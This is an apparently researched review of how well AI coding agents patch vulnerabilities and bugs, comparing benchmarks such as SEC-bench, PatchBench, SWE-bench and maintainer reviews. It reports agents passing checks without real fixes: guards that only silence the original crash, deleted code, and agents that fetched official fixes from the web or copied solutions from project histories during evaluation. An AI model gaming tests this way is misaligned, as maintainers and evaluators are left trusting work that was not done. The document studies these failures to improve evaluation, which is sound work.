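Most patching benchmarks accept a patch if the program builds, the original PoC no longer crashes it and, perhaps, the old tests still pass. Agents have improved very quickly on checks like these. Meta (2025) credits Google with pioneering the use of language models on crashes found by fuzzing, in a project that fixed 15 per cent of the crashes in Google's own collection. In 2026, Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on SEC-bench, which contains 300 real C and C++ flaws and tests patches by rerunning only the original PoC. The agent passed on 97.3 per cent of the flaws.

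Shen and colleagues doubted that it had repaired that many. It might have stopped crashes without removing their cause, or reproduced fixes that its model had seen in training. They looked for signs of both, then built their own benchmark, PatchBench, to make both much harder.

### Patching the place where the program crashed

Codex changed a function on the stack trace in the sanitizer's report in 81 per cent of its patches for SEC-bench. This is often the right place, but the developers had fixed 92 of the 300 flaws elsewhere. In 64 per cent of those 92 cases, Codex still changed a function on the trace and passed.

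The mruby bug shows how a repair at the crash site can fail. When a Ruby program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, mruby's compiler puts each argument in its own slot. With 15 or more, it puts them all in an array that takes up a single slot. The virtual machine, the part of mruby that runs the compiled program, counts the arguments to determine which arrangement the compiler used.

Some assignments add two extra arguments to the ones the programmer lists. With 13 listed arguments the total is 15, so the compiler should pack them into an array. Instead, it compared the 13 with the wrong limit, 14, and left them unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments and treated an ordinary value as the array's address. The sanitizer reported the resulting bad read, and its trace contained only virtual machine functions.

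The developers corrected the limit in the compiler, while the agent made the virtual machine check that the value was an array before reading it. The agent added this check to only one of the several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused a bad read. When the first argument was an array, the check succeeded, and the virtual machine silently unpacked that array as if it were the whole argument list.

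### Fixes the agent may have seen before

To look for memorised patches, Shen and colleagues scored how closely each agent's patch resembled the developers' fix:

similarity = 0.3 × A + 0.3 × B + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × D

A measures how many short sequences of code the two patches share, and B does the same but gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. C compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data moves through it. The score ignores comments and the wording of error messages, and it treats added and removed lines as different. Shen and colleagues counted any patch that scored above 0.75 as memorised. When they tested this threshold against human judgements of similarity on 100 further patches, it produced no false positives.

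On average, 25 per cent of the agents' patches for SEC-bench exceeded the threshold. When the same models received only the vulnerable code, without tools or the rest of the repository, 11 per cent did. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall more of what it has memorised.

An agent's patch may resemble the developers' fix for other reasons. If the natural repair is a one-line length check, a competent outsider will write much the same line as the developers, and an agent that can read the whole repository is more likely to find that repair. An agent may also look up the fix. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench leaves each project's full version history in place, including the later fix, and doesn't block internet access. In their trial runs, one agent fetched the official fix from the web. Another searched the project's history for an earlier version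 of the same bug and followed the old fix almost line by line, as a sensible developer would.

Stricter checks can't catch these patches, because a copied fix is usually a correct one. A benchmark has to change the task instead.

### How PatchBench works

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws that the developers had fixed outside the crash trace. They also required the program to reach the faulty code by a fairly different route from the one that led to the crash. If F is the set of functions on the trace when the program first reaches the code that needs fixing, and C is the set on the trace at the crash, the rule was:

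|F ∩ C| / |F ∪ C| ≤ 1/2

So at most half of the functions involved could appear on both traces. Shen and colleagues then moved each flaw into the newest version of its project in which the flaw still worked. They also rewrote the code around it, for instance by renaming variables and rearranging blocks, so that the old fix would no longer fit. Among the three agents they checked for memorised patches, the share above the threshold fell to between 0 and 1.4 per cent.

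Each agent received the repository, the PoC, the sanitizer's report, and commands for building the program and rerunning the PoC. It was instructed to fix the root cause. It had no web access and, in most cases, could spend up to $5 per task.

Shen and colleagues then tested each patch with the original PoC and a set of related inputs that crashed the unpatched program in the same way. A fuzzer that stays close to the PoC's path through the code supplied a median of 33 of these inputs per flaw, and an ordinary fuzzer supplied four. They also ran harmless inputs, which the patched program had to handle without new sanitizer errors and with the same final output as a copy with a carefully checked reference fix. Finally, the patched program had to pass every project test that the reference copy passed.

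The table shows the percentage of tasks on which seven of the 11 agents passed each check. "Behaviour preserved" combines the harmless inputs and the project's tests. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes everything.

| Agent | Original PoC stopped | Related crashes stopped | Behaviour preserved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
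| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

Codex stopped the proof-of-concept crash about as often as it had on SEC-bench, so it didn't need to remember a fix to stop a crash. But it solved only 59.2 per cent of the tasks. Counting stopped crashes is also a poor way to rank agents. In the same scaffold, GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

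The agents did best on the PoC check, the only one they had a ready-made command for. They could rerun the PoC after every edit until the crash disappeared, but had to think of tests for everything else themselves. Codex failed the project's own test suite on about a tenth of the tasks, even though the suite was in the repository. This fits the weaker version of the claim, that agents write good patches when they get feedback on whether they have succeeded, and judge their work less well when they don't.

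Shen and colleagues let three of the agents spend up to $25 per task, but the extra money hardly improved their scores. Codex rose from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent with a $15 limit and did not improve beyond that. Claude Code gained 1.4 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.3. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

The three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than Codex, although all of them had access to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was partly because of their designs. One component of Atlantis, for example, restricts every patch to a single function, a rule that made sense for the weaker models of 2025. Buttercup failed to find the relevant code and produced no patch in 23.5 per cent of tasks.

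### Four ways to silence a crash

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check. In 41 of them, Codex had added a guard near the reported crash, such as a length check or an early exit. In rdkit, a chemistry library, its patch enlarged one array just before the program would have written past its end. Other inputs carried the same bad values to different arrays and overflowed those.

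Some patches stopped every related crash but left the program producing incorrect results. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, had a loop that skipped certain faces of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the finished model.

Agents also deleted code. Deletion can be the right fix, for example when a program releases the same memory twice and the patch removes the second release. But Buttercup's patch for nDPI, which analyses network traffic, removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Most patches from GenProg, the repair tool from before language models, were destructive in the same way.

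Agents sometimes wrote guards so broad that they rejected valid inputs, but this was the least common mistake. More often, their guards were too narrow and blocked only the PoC.

In the table, Codex failed the behaviour checks on 29 per cent of tasks and the crash checks on 18 per cent. Some of the behaviour failures were incomplete repairs that no longer crashed. Wrong output is often a sign that the original flaw is still there, as in the mruby case. Shen and colleagues read all 18 of Codex's patches that failed only the comparison of outputs, and found that none had properly fixed the flaw. The gap between the two rates is therefore not clear evidence for the theoretical prediction that agents would miss damage to normal behaviour more often than a remaining crash.

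### How far the PatchBench figures apply

Shen and colleagues selected these tasks because they are hard, so 59 per cent isn't an estimate of how often agents repair flaws in general. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix lay outside the crash trace for 92 of 300 flaws, or 31 per cent. If agents patched 40 per cent of such flaws incorrectly and all the others correctly, about 12 per cent of their patches would be wrong. The true figure is presumably higher, since agents also make mistakes on easier flaws.

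The checks also let some bad patches through. Checking by hand, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1 per cent of Codex's accepted patches and 6.8 per cent of Atlantis's left the root cause partly unfixed. Correcting for this would lower Codex's score from 59 to about 55 per cent.

A more basic problem is that maintainers can't run the most informative check, because it compares the patched program's outputs with those of a reference fix, and a maintainer who had one wouldn't need the agent. They can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, as Sarker and Lahiri did, but this can flag correct patches, because a correct fix may change the program's behavior. The developers' fix for mruby, for example, makes the program accept calls that it used to mishandle.

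### The developers' own tests

Another way to check a patch is to run the tests that developers added with their own fix. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs with such tests from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and hid the tests from the agents.

The crash in PHP's `range()` function shows what these tests add. The old version gave each type of value a numeric code, added the codes of the two endpoints, and treated a large enough sum as a sign that both were text. A decimal number and an array also produce a large enough sum, so PHP tried to read the decimal number as text and crashed.

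The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of each endpoint's type. The stricter patch kept the sum but raised an error just before the point of the crash unless both endpoints were text. Only the developers' new test distinguishes the two patches. It calls `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP is supposed to convert the text '0' into a number and return a list.

Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude on all 112 bugs in the same scaffold, OpenCode. The agents received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC.

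| Model | PoC stopped | Old tests passed | Developers' new tests passed | Share of PoC-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The old tests barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Nearly every patch passed, and patches from Sonnet 4.0, the weakest model, passed most often.

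In another experiment, Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 the PoC for each of the 62 Go bugs, as a short, readable program. Its patches then stopped the PoC on 16 more bugs than before, but passed the developers' tests on only four more. In C and C++, where the PoC was usually an opaque data file and the agent already had the sanitizer's report, access to the PoC changed neither result.

### When a failed test doesn't mean a bad fix

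A patch can fail a developer's test for reasons unrelated to its quality. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the root cause correctly and then, as instructed, wrote a test for the fix. The developers had changed the same test in the same file. The evaluation software couldn't add their version on top of the agent's, so it recorded a failure. Collisions like this affected up to about 32 per cent of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues avoid them by restoring the original test files before adding the developers' tests, but they surveyed other benchmarks and found several that don't handle the problem.

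A test can also reject a valid fix because it accepts only one of several possible solutions. *CVE-Bench*, which tests agents on published vulnerabilities, issued a correction in May 2026 because five of its security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven points. Meta's AutoPatchBench benchmark could also reject valid fixes because it compares the program's internal state partway through a run. Shen and colleagues object that two correct programs can reach the same result by different steps.

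A fair test checks only for behaviour that a careful programmer could have known about. PHP is meant to accept a number paired with a numeral written as text, so an agent that breaks this has made a real mistake. Failing a patch over the wording of a new error message would be harsher. Le and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of failure, so some of the failed patches may be acceptable. But even if Opus 4.7's score rose by seven points, the largest correction in *CVE-Bench*, it would reach only about 68 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for stopping the PoC.

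Passing developers' tests doesn't prove that a patch is good either, since those tests cover only a few inputs. Many flaws have no such test. PatchEval, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, provides runnable tests for 230 published vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which evaluates a repair system on PatchEval, found both a proof-of-concept exploit and a test suite for only 176 of them, and dropped seven more because the benchmark's test files didn't compile.

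*ExploreRepair* also used VulnLoc+, a collection of 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities with no unit tests, but excluded five because the proof-of-concept test already passed on the unpatched program, so an agent that changed nothing would have earned credit for a fix.

Published error rates can also understate how often a patch that looks successful is wrong. *ExploreRepair* defines its "overfitting rate" as the share of all flaws for which a patch stops the PoC but fails the unit tests. Suppose a system attempts 100 flaws, stops the PoC on 60 and passes the tests on 45 of those. Its overfitting rate is 15 per cent. But 15 of the 60 patches that stopped the PoC were wrong, so the relevant error rate for a maintainer who has one of them is 25 per cent.

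### The dispute over 1Password's study

The lowest success rates come from a study by the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six flaws became public between March and May 2026. Hoodlet explains in Bressers's *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026) that the team wanted flaws too recent for the models to have memorised the fixes.

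The team varied how the agent worked (one attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, or free exploration) and what its instructions said about the flaw. Some of the instructions were deliberately wrong. The team ran each of two models 20 times on each of six flaws under all 27 combinations, which produced 6,480 patches. It excluded 400 because the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix. The two models then graded every remaining patch, and the team averaged their grades.

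According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the remaining 6,080 patches fell into these groups:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and preserved other behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. One flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, let user input reach a component that could run commands. Both models often tried to neutralise suspicious characters in the input, but a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

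Critics soon attacked the study. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide published by OpenSSF, summarises a Trail of Bits review that found some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests. The study also used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest. By Trail of Bits' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 per cent) blocked the exploit the agent was given, though Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking an exploit is not the same as fully repairing the flaw.

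Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that it was a partner in the OpenAI programme whose patches the 1Password paper criticises. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also found arithmetic errors in the paper and faulted it for overlooking earlier research such as AutoPatchBench. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a much angrier post, makes one useful objection, that the study has no human baseline. It argues that the first human fix was also defective in the two projects where the paper allows a check.

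The criticism of the prompts is fair, so 26 per cent is a poor estimate of what a sensible user would get. 1Password's own breakdown is more helpful. With correct, carefully checked guidance, 31 per cent of patches were clean fixes, compared with 15 per cent with wrong guidance. Wrong guidance therefore made the results much worse, but it doesn't explain most of the failures. It's unclear how far to trust the grades, because the models that wrote the patches also judged them. The test also covered only six flaws, all with complicated fixes, so it is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

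The study does support PatchBench's finding that a weak check hides faulty patches. Trail of Bits counted 86 per cent of patches as blocking the known exploit. The graders judged that 46 per cent removed the flaw without adding another, and that 26 per cent did so without breaking anything else. These counts cover different sets of patches, so the drop is approximate, but it is too large to be explained by that difference alone.

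Mierczuk and colleagues also argue, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch often understands it well enough to write one. If so, reviewing mostly wrong patches saves a maintainer little time. Anthropic, replying to 1Password, agreed that generating patches has outpaced verifying them. It recommended running the patched program instead of only reading the patch, and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

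### Whether the gap is closing

Both PatchBench and the study of developers' tests suggest that newer models write patches that pass stricter checks more often. Le and colleagues found that about 43 per cent of the patches from the two Sonnet models that stopped the PoC failed the developers' tests, compared with 33 per cent for Opus 4.7. With about 100 patches per model and only one run of each, some of that difference could be luck.

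For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues also ran a weaker and a stronger model from each company in OpenHands. Among patches that stopped the PoC, the share that passed every other check rose from 44 per cent for GPT-5 to 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It rose from 44 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 55 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 57 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Team Atlanta found the same trend when it repeated its test on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents have probably improved further.

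The gap is closing, but it is still wide enough to affect the comparison between finding and fixing. GPT-5.4 scores higher at patching than at finding in CyberGym-E2E, but that lead would disappear if 22 per cent of its patches were wrong. Team Atlanta's reviewers rejected nearly that share of the best agents' passing patches, and 33 per cent of Opus 4.7's failed the developers' tests. It is therefore a close call whether finding or fixing is harder for the strongest models. The order is clearer for older models, since about 70 per cent of Opus 4.5's patches would have to be wrong to reverse it.

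Bigger budgets may help agents more with finding flaws than with fixing them. Extra money made Opus 4.6 much better at finding flaws in CyberGym-E2E, but it barely raised the share of tasks that agents solved on PatchBench. An agent looking for a flaw can keep trying inputs until the sanitizer reports a fault, but once an agent's patch stops the PoC from working, it gets no similar signal that something is still wrong.

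## Ordinary bug fixes: SWE-bench and human review

Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. If the photo program sorts pictures in the wrong order, an attacker gains nothing. The program doesn't crash either, so a sanitizer reports nothing, and the only automatic oracle is a test that somebody has written. Agents' results on such bugs help show whether their faulty patches are a problem only in security or in bug fixing generally.

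### How SWE-bench scores a fix

The best-known benchmark of ordinary fixes is SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a public bug report or change request. The project's developers resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging. As *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains, the benchmark's builders kept only merged pull requests that were linked to an issue and changed the tests. They then ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the fix and passed after it.

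The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that the agent's patch must pass: tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and regression tests.

On SWE-bench, an agent has to decide for itself when the bug is fixed, whereas in CyberGym-E2E's patch-only task it could run the validation script as it worked. The issue describes the bug, so the agent doesn't have to find it, and the scores can't show whether finding or fixing is harder.

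In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard version. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9 per cent.

### Wrong patches that pass

Developers write tests to check their own fix, so those tests may miss wrong fixes that someone else might attempt. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. The researchers ran all of each project's test files on 877 patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench, which showed that 68 of them (7.8 per cent) were wrong.

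They then had a language model write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It succeeded for 29.6 per cent of the patches. A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11 per cent of all the passing patches were wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 30 per cent.

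One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A bug made it reject ordinary points too when users switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again, but also ones with imaginary coordinates. The developers had corrected the check instead.

Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something that had worked before, and six left part of the original bug in place. This fits the theoretical prediction that agents are more likely to miss damage to intended behaviour than a remaining bug. But the sample is small, and the projects' older tests, which exposed half of these patches, are better at catching new damage than at catching unfixed bugs.

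In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add missing tests. One issue asked for a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a charting library, to handle missing values in either of two lists. The developers' test had missing values in both lists, so an agent's patch passed even though it raised an error when only one list had them. The researchers also found that SWE-bench's software misread some test logs, for instance when a test's name and result were on different lines. After correcting both problems, they identified 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes on Verified and a smaller set called Lite. Errors in test scripts had also inflated GenProg's results years earlier.

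*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter retest, in which GPT-5 first wrote tests for code around each fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 per cent) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which put it in fifth place. The tests from *UTBoost* had rejected only 1 per cent of the same patches, so a low error rate may only mean that the tests are weak.

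Some of the new tests were too strict at first, and the researchers corrected them for 53 tasks. Leaving those tasks out reduces the rejected share to 15 per cent. Some of the remaining mistakes are minor. In Django, a web framework, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. These patches work unless somebody has set the password as a number.

A range of 15 to 20 per cent is close to the share of faulty fixes that Team Atlanta found among the best agents' passing patches for security flaws. The two groups used different bugs and checks, but the similarity suggests that faulty fixes are not specific to security.

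The share of passing patches that are wrong may not have fallen much as scores rose. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) checked a GPT-4 agent's passing patches by hand and classed 22 per cent as incorrect or incomplete. That agent's reported score on Verified was only 22.4 per cent.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a successor whose tasks require larger changes and cover several programming languages. Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on the stronger tests, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

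### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of the opposite error. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to the developers' own solution. One task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description left out. For one SymPy task, the developers' pull request fixed three bugs, but the agent received the description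 of only one.

The flawed tasks OpenAI found make up about 16 per cent of the 500, even if all the tasks outside the audit are sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 per cent. If OpenAI's count is right, a perfect agent that had never seen the fixes might score only about 84 per cent.

But some of the fixes were in the agents' training data. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce developers' fixes or exact details of the tasks from memory. Remembering a fix is especially useful when a test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about when Django had introduced it. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) had already found that agents did much worse on newer issues, where the best score was 19.25 per cent.

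So some wrong patches pass and some correct ones fail. These errors may partly cancel out in an agent's total score, but that doesn't help a maintainer decide whether to accept a particular patch.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions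 from the projects' histories.

Some newer benchmarks test the grader as well as the agent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks written by working engineers. For nearly half of them, the grader also had to correctly classify a set of control patches, including valid alternatives, lazy fixes and attempts to fool it. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5 per cent.

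These scores include partial credit. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. The tasks are much larger than typical bug fixes (the median reference solution changes 471 lines), and Pigott chose them because current models found them hard. The scores therefore don't mean that agents have become worse at small fixes.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can notice problems that no test covers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review agents' patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and they were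 not told who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier, so human review is evidently inconsistent too. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower than their automatic test scores.

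A rejected patch isn't necessarily incorrect. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't solve the issue, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two mean that the patch doesn't work properly. The Decoder reported that many rejections were for functional errors. The mix also varied between models. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor code quality and fewer that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Claude models.

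The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When METR counted patches that were at least 80 per cent ready as successes, a standard that about 85 per cent of the human fixes met, the agents still scored roughly half as high as they did on the automatic tests, so minor objections don't explain the whole gap. The share of passing patches that didn't work is therefore lower than half, but quite possibly higher than the 15 to 20 per cent that stricter tests detect.

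The maintainers also looked for the opposite error, where the tests reject a valid patch. They reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found this error for only one issue. OpenAI found far more unfair tests, but it looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. Weak agents usually fail because their patches are wrong, but as agents improve, unfair tests account for more of the remaining failures.

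METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR expects better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

### A company that doubled its output

In everyday work, developers can correct an agent before they merge its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

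| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on in review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Developers can undo a bad change with another pull request, called a revert. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the number of all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share that were reverts fell slightly. That share should have grown if AI had filled the code with obvious faults.

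This is good evidence that quality did not collapse. If half of the merged changes had not worked, as METR's results might suggest, people would probably have noticed. The two studies are compatible because METR tested uncorrected patches, while the company's developers could guide the agent and revise or discard its work.

Smaller changes in quality are much harder to detect this way. The share of changes that end up reverted is roughly:

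share reverted = share faulty × chance that someone notices × chance that they respond with a revert

Suppose 10 per cent of changes are faulty, and people notice 40 per cent of the faulty changes and revert half of those they notice. They then revert 2 per cent of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 20 per cent and the share noticed halves to 20 per cent, the revert rate is still 2 per cent.

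People at this company had less opportunity to notice faults before merging because they reviewed and commented on a smaller share of the changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for pull requests that used AI, and to 46 per cent for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review.

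Developers also often respond to a fault by writing another fix on top rather than reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer at the company rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did check whether the author of an AI-written change was especially likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository within a week. These authors submitted more fixes but also more new features, and the difference between the two increases was not significant. This check would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that appeared a month later.

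The measure also has a weakness. He and colleagues counted the share of pull requests that were reverts, which is not quite the share of changes that people later reverted. When output is growing quickly, this month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier months, when people made fewer changes, so the measure understates how often changes are reverted.

Reverts are least informative about incomplete fixes, the kind of mistake that matters most for security. If the photo program's developers merged the length check in the display function, nobody would have a reason to revert it until an attacker exploited the unprotected export function.

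## How well agents judge findings and patches

Maintainers have to decide which bug reports and patches to trust, but most benchmark scores don't measure that judgement. Studies that do ask models for a verdict differ in whether they let the model run the code. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), running the code grounds the verdict in what the program does but requires set-up for each project, while just reading it takes less work but is less reliable, partly because style can influence the verdict.

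### Telling a flaw from its fix

In one test of judgement, a model is shown a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after the developers' fix, and has to say whether each is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues introduced this paired test with their PrimeVul dataset. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.9 per cent of the pairs right.

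Newer models have barely improved on that when they can only read the function. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models on PrimeVul and five other sets of pairs. The models judged both versions correctly in 6 to 25 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the set. The table shows four of the models on the largest set, 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions.

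| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the fixed version | Right on both | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 11% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 65% | 56% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 caught 93 per cent of the flaws and recognised only 16 per cent of the fixes, which is close to the result of calling every function vulnerable. A program that did that would catch all the flaws and recognise none of the fixes. The 93 per cent therefore isn't evidence of skill at finding flaws, even though the gap between the two figures seems to fit the claim that agents are worse at verifying fixes. The problem isn't visible in F1, a common score that combines hits and false alarms. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models on this set, 0.67, but a program that flags everything would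 get the same score.

Flipping a coin for each function would get 25 per cent of the pairs right, a higher share than nearly every model achieved. It would also get both functions wrong in 25 per cent of pairs, whereas Opus 4.8 did so in only 2 per cent. When Opus gave different answers for the two versions, it was right about nine times in ten. The stronger models usually missed what the patch had changed, but they mostly understood the change when they noticed it.

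Some of these pairs may be impossible to judge from one function. The photo program's display function is dangerous only if the reader hasn't already checked the caption length, and the model isn't shown the reader's code. Nobody measured how well people judge the pairs. The code does seem to contain some clues, because a simple classifier trained on open models' internal activations picked out the vulnerable version in 78 per cent of pairs whose two versions were similar in length. But it relied mostly on code the patch added, and did little better than chance when a patch removed code.

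*Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) found that smaller models trained specially to detect vulnerabilities often rate the fixed version of a function as more dangerous than the vulnerable one, especially when the fix makes the function longer.

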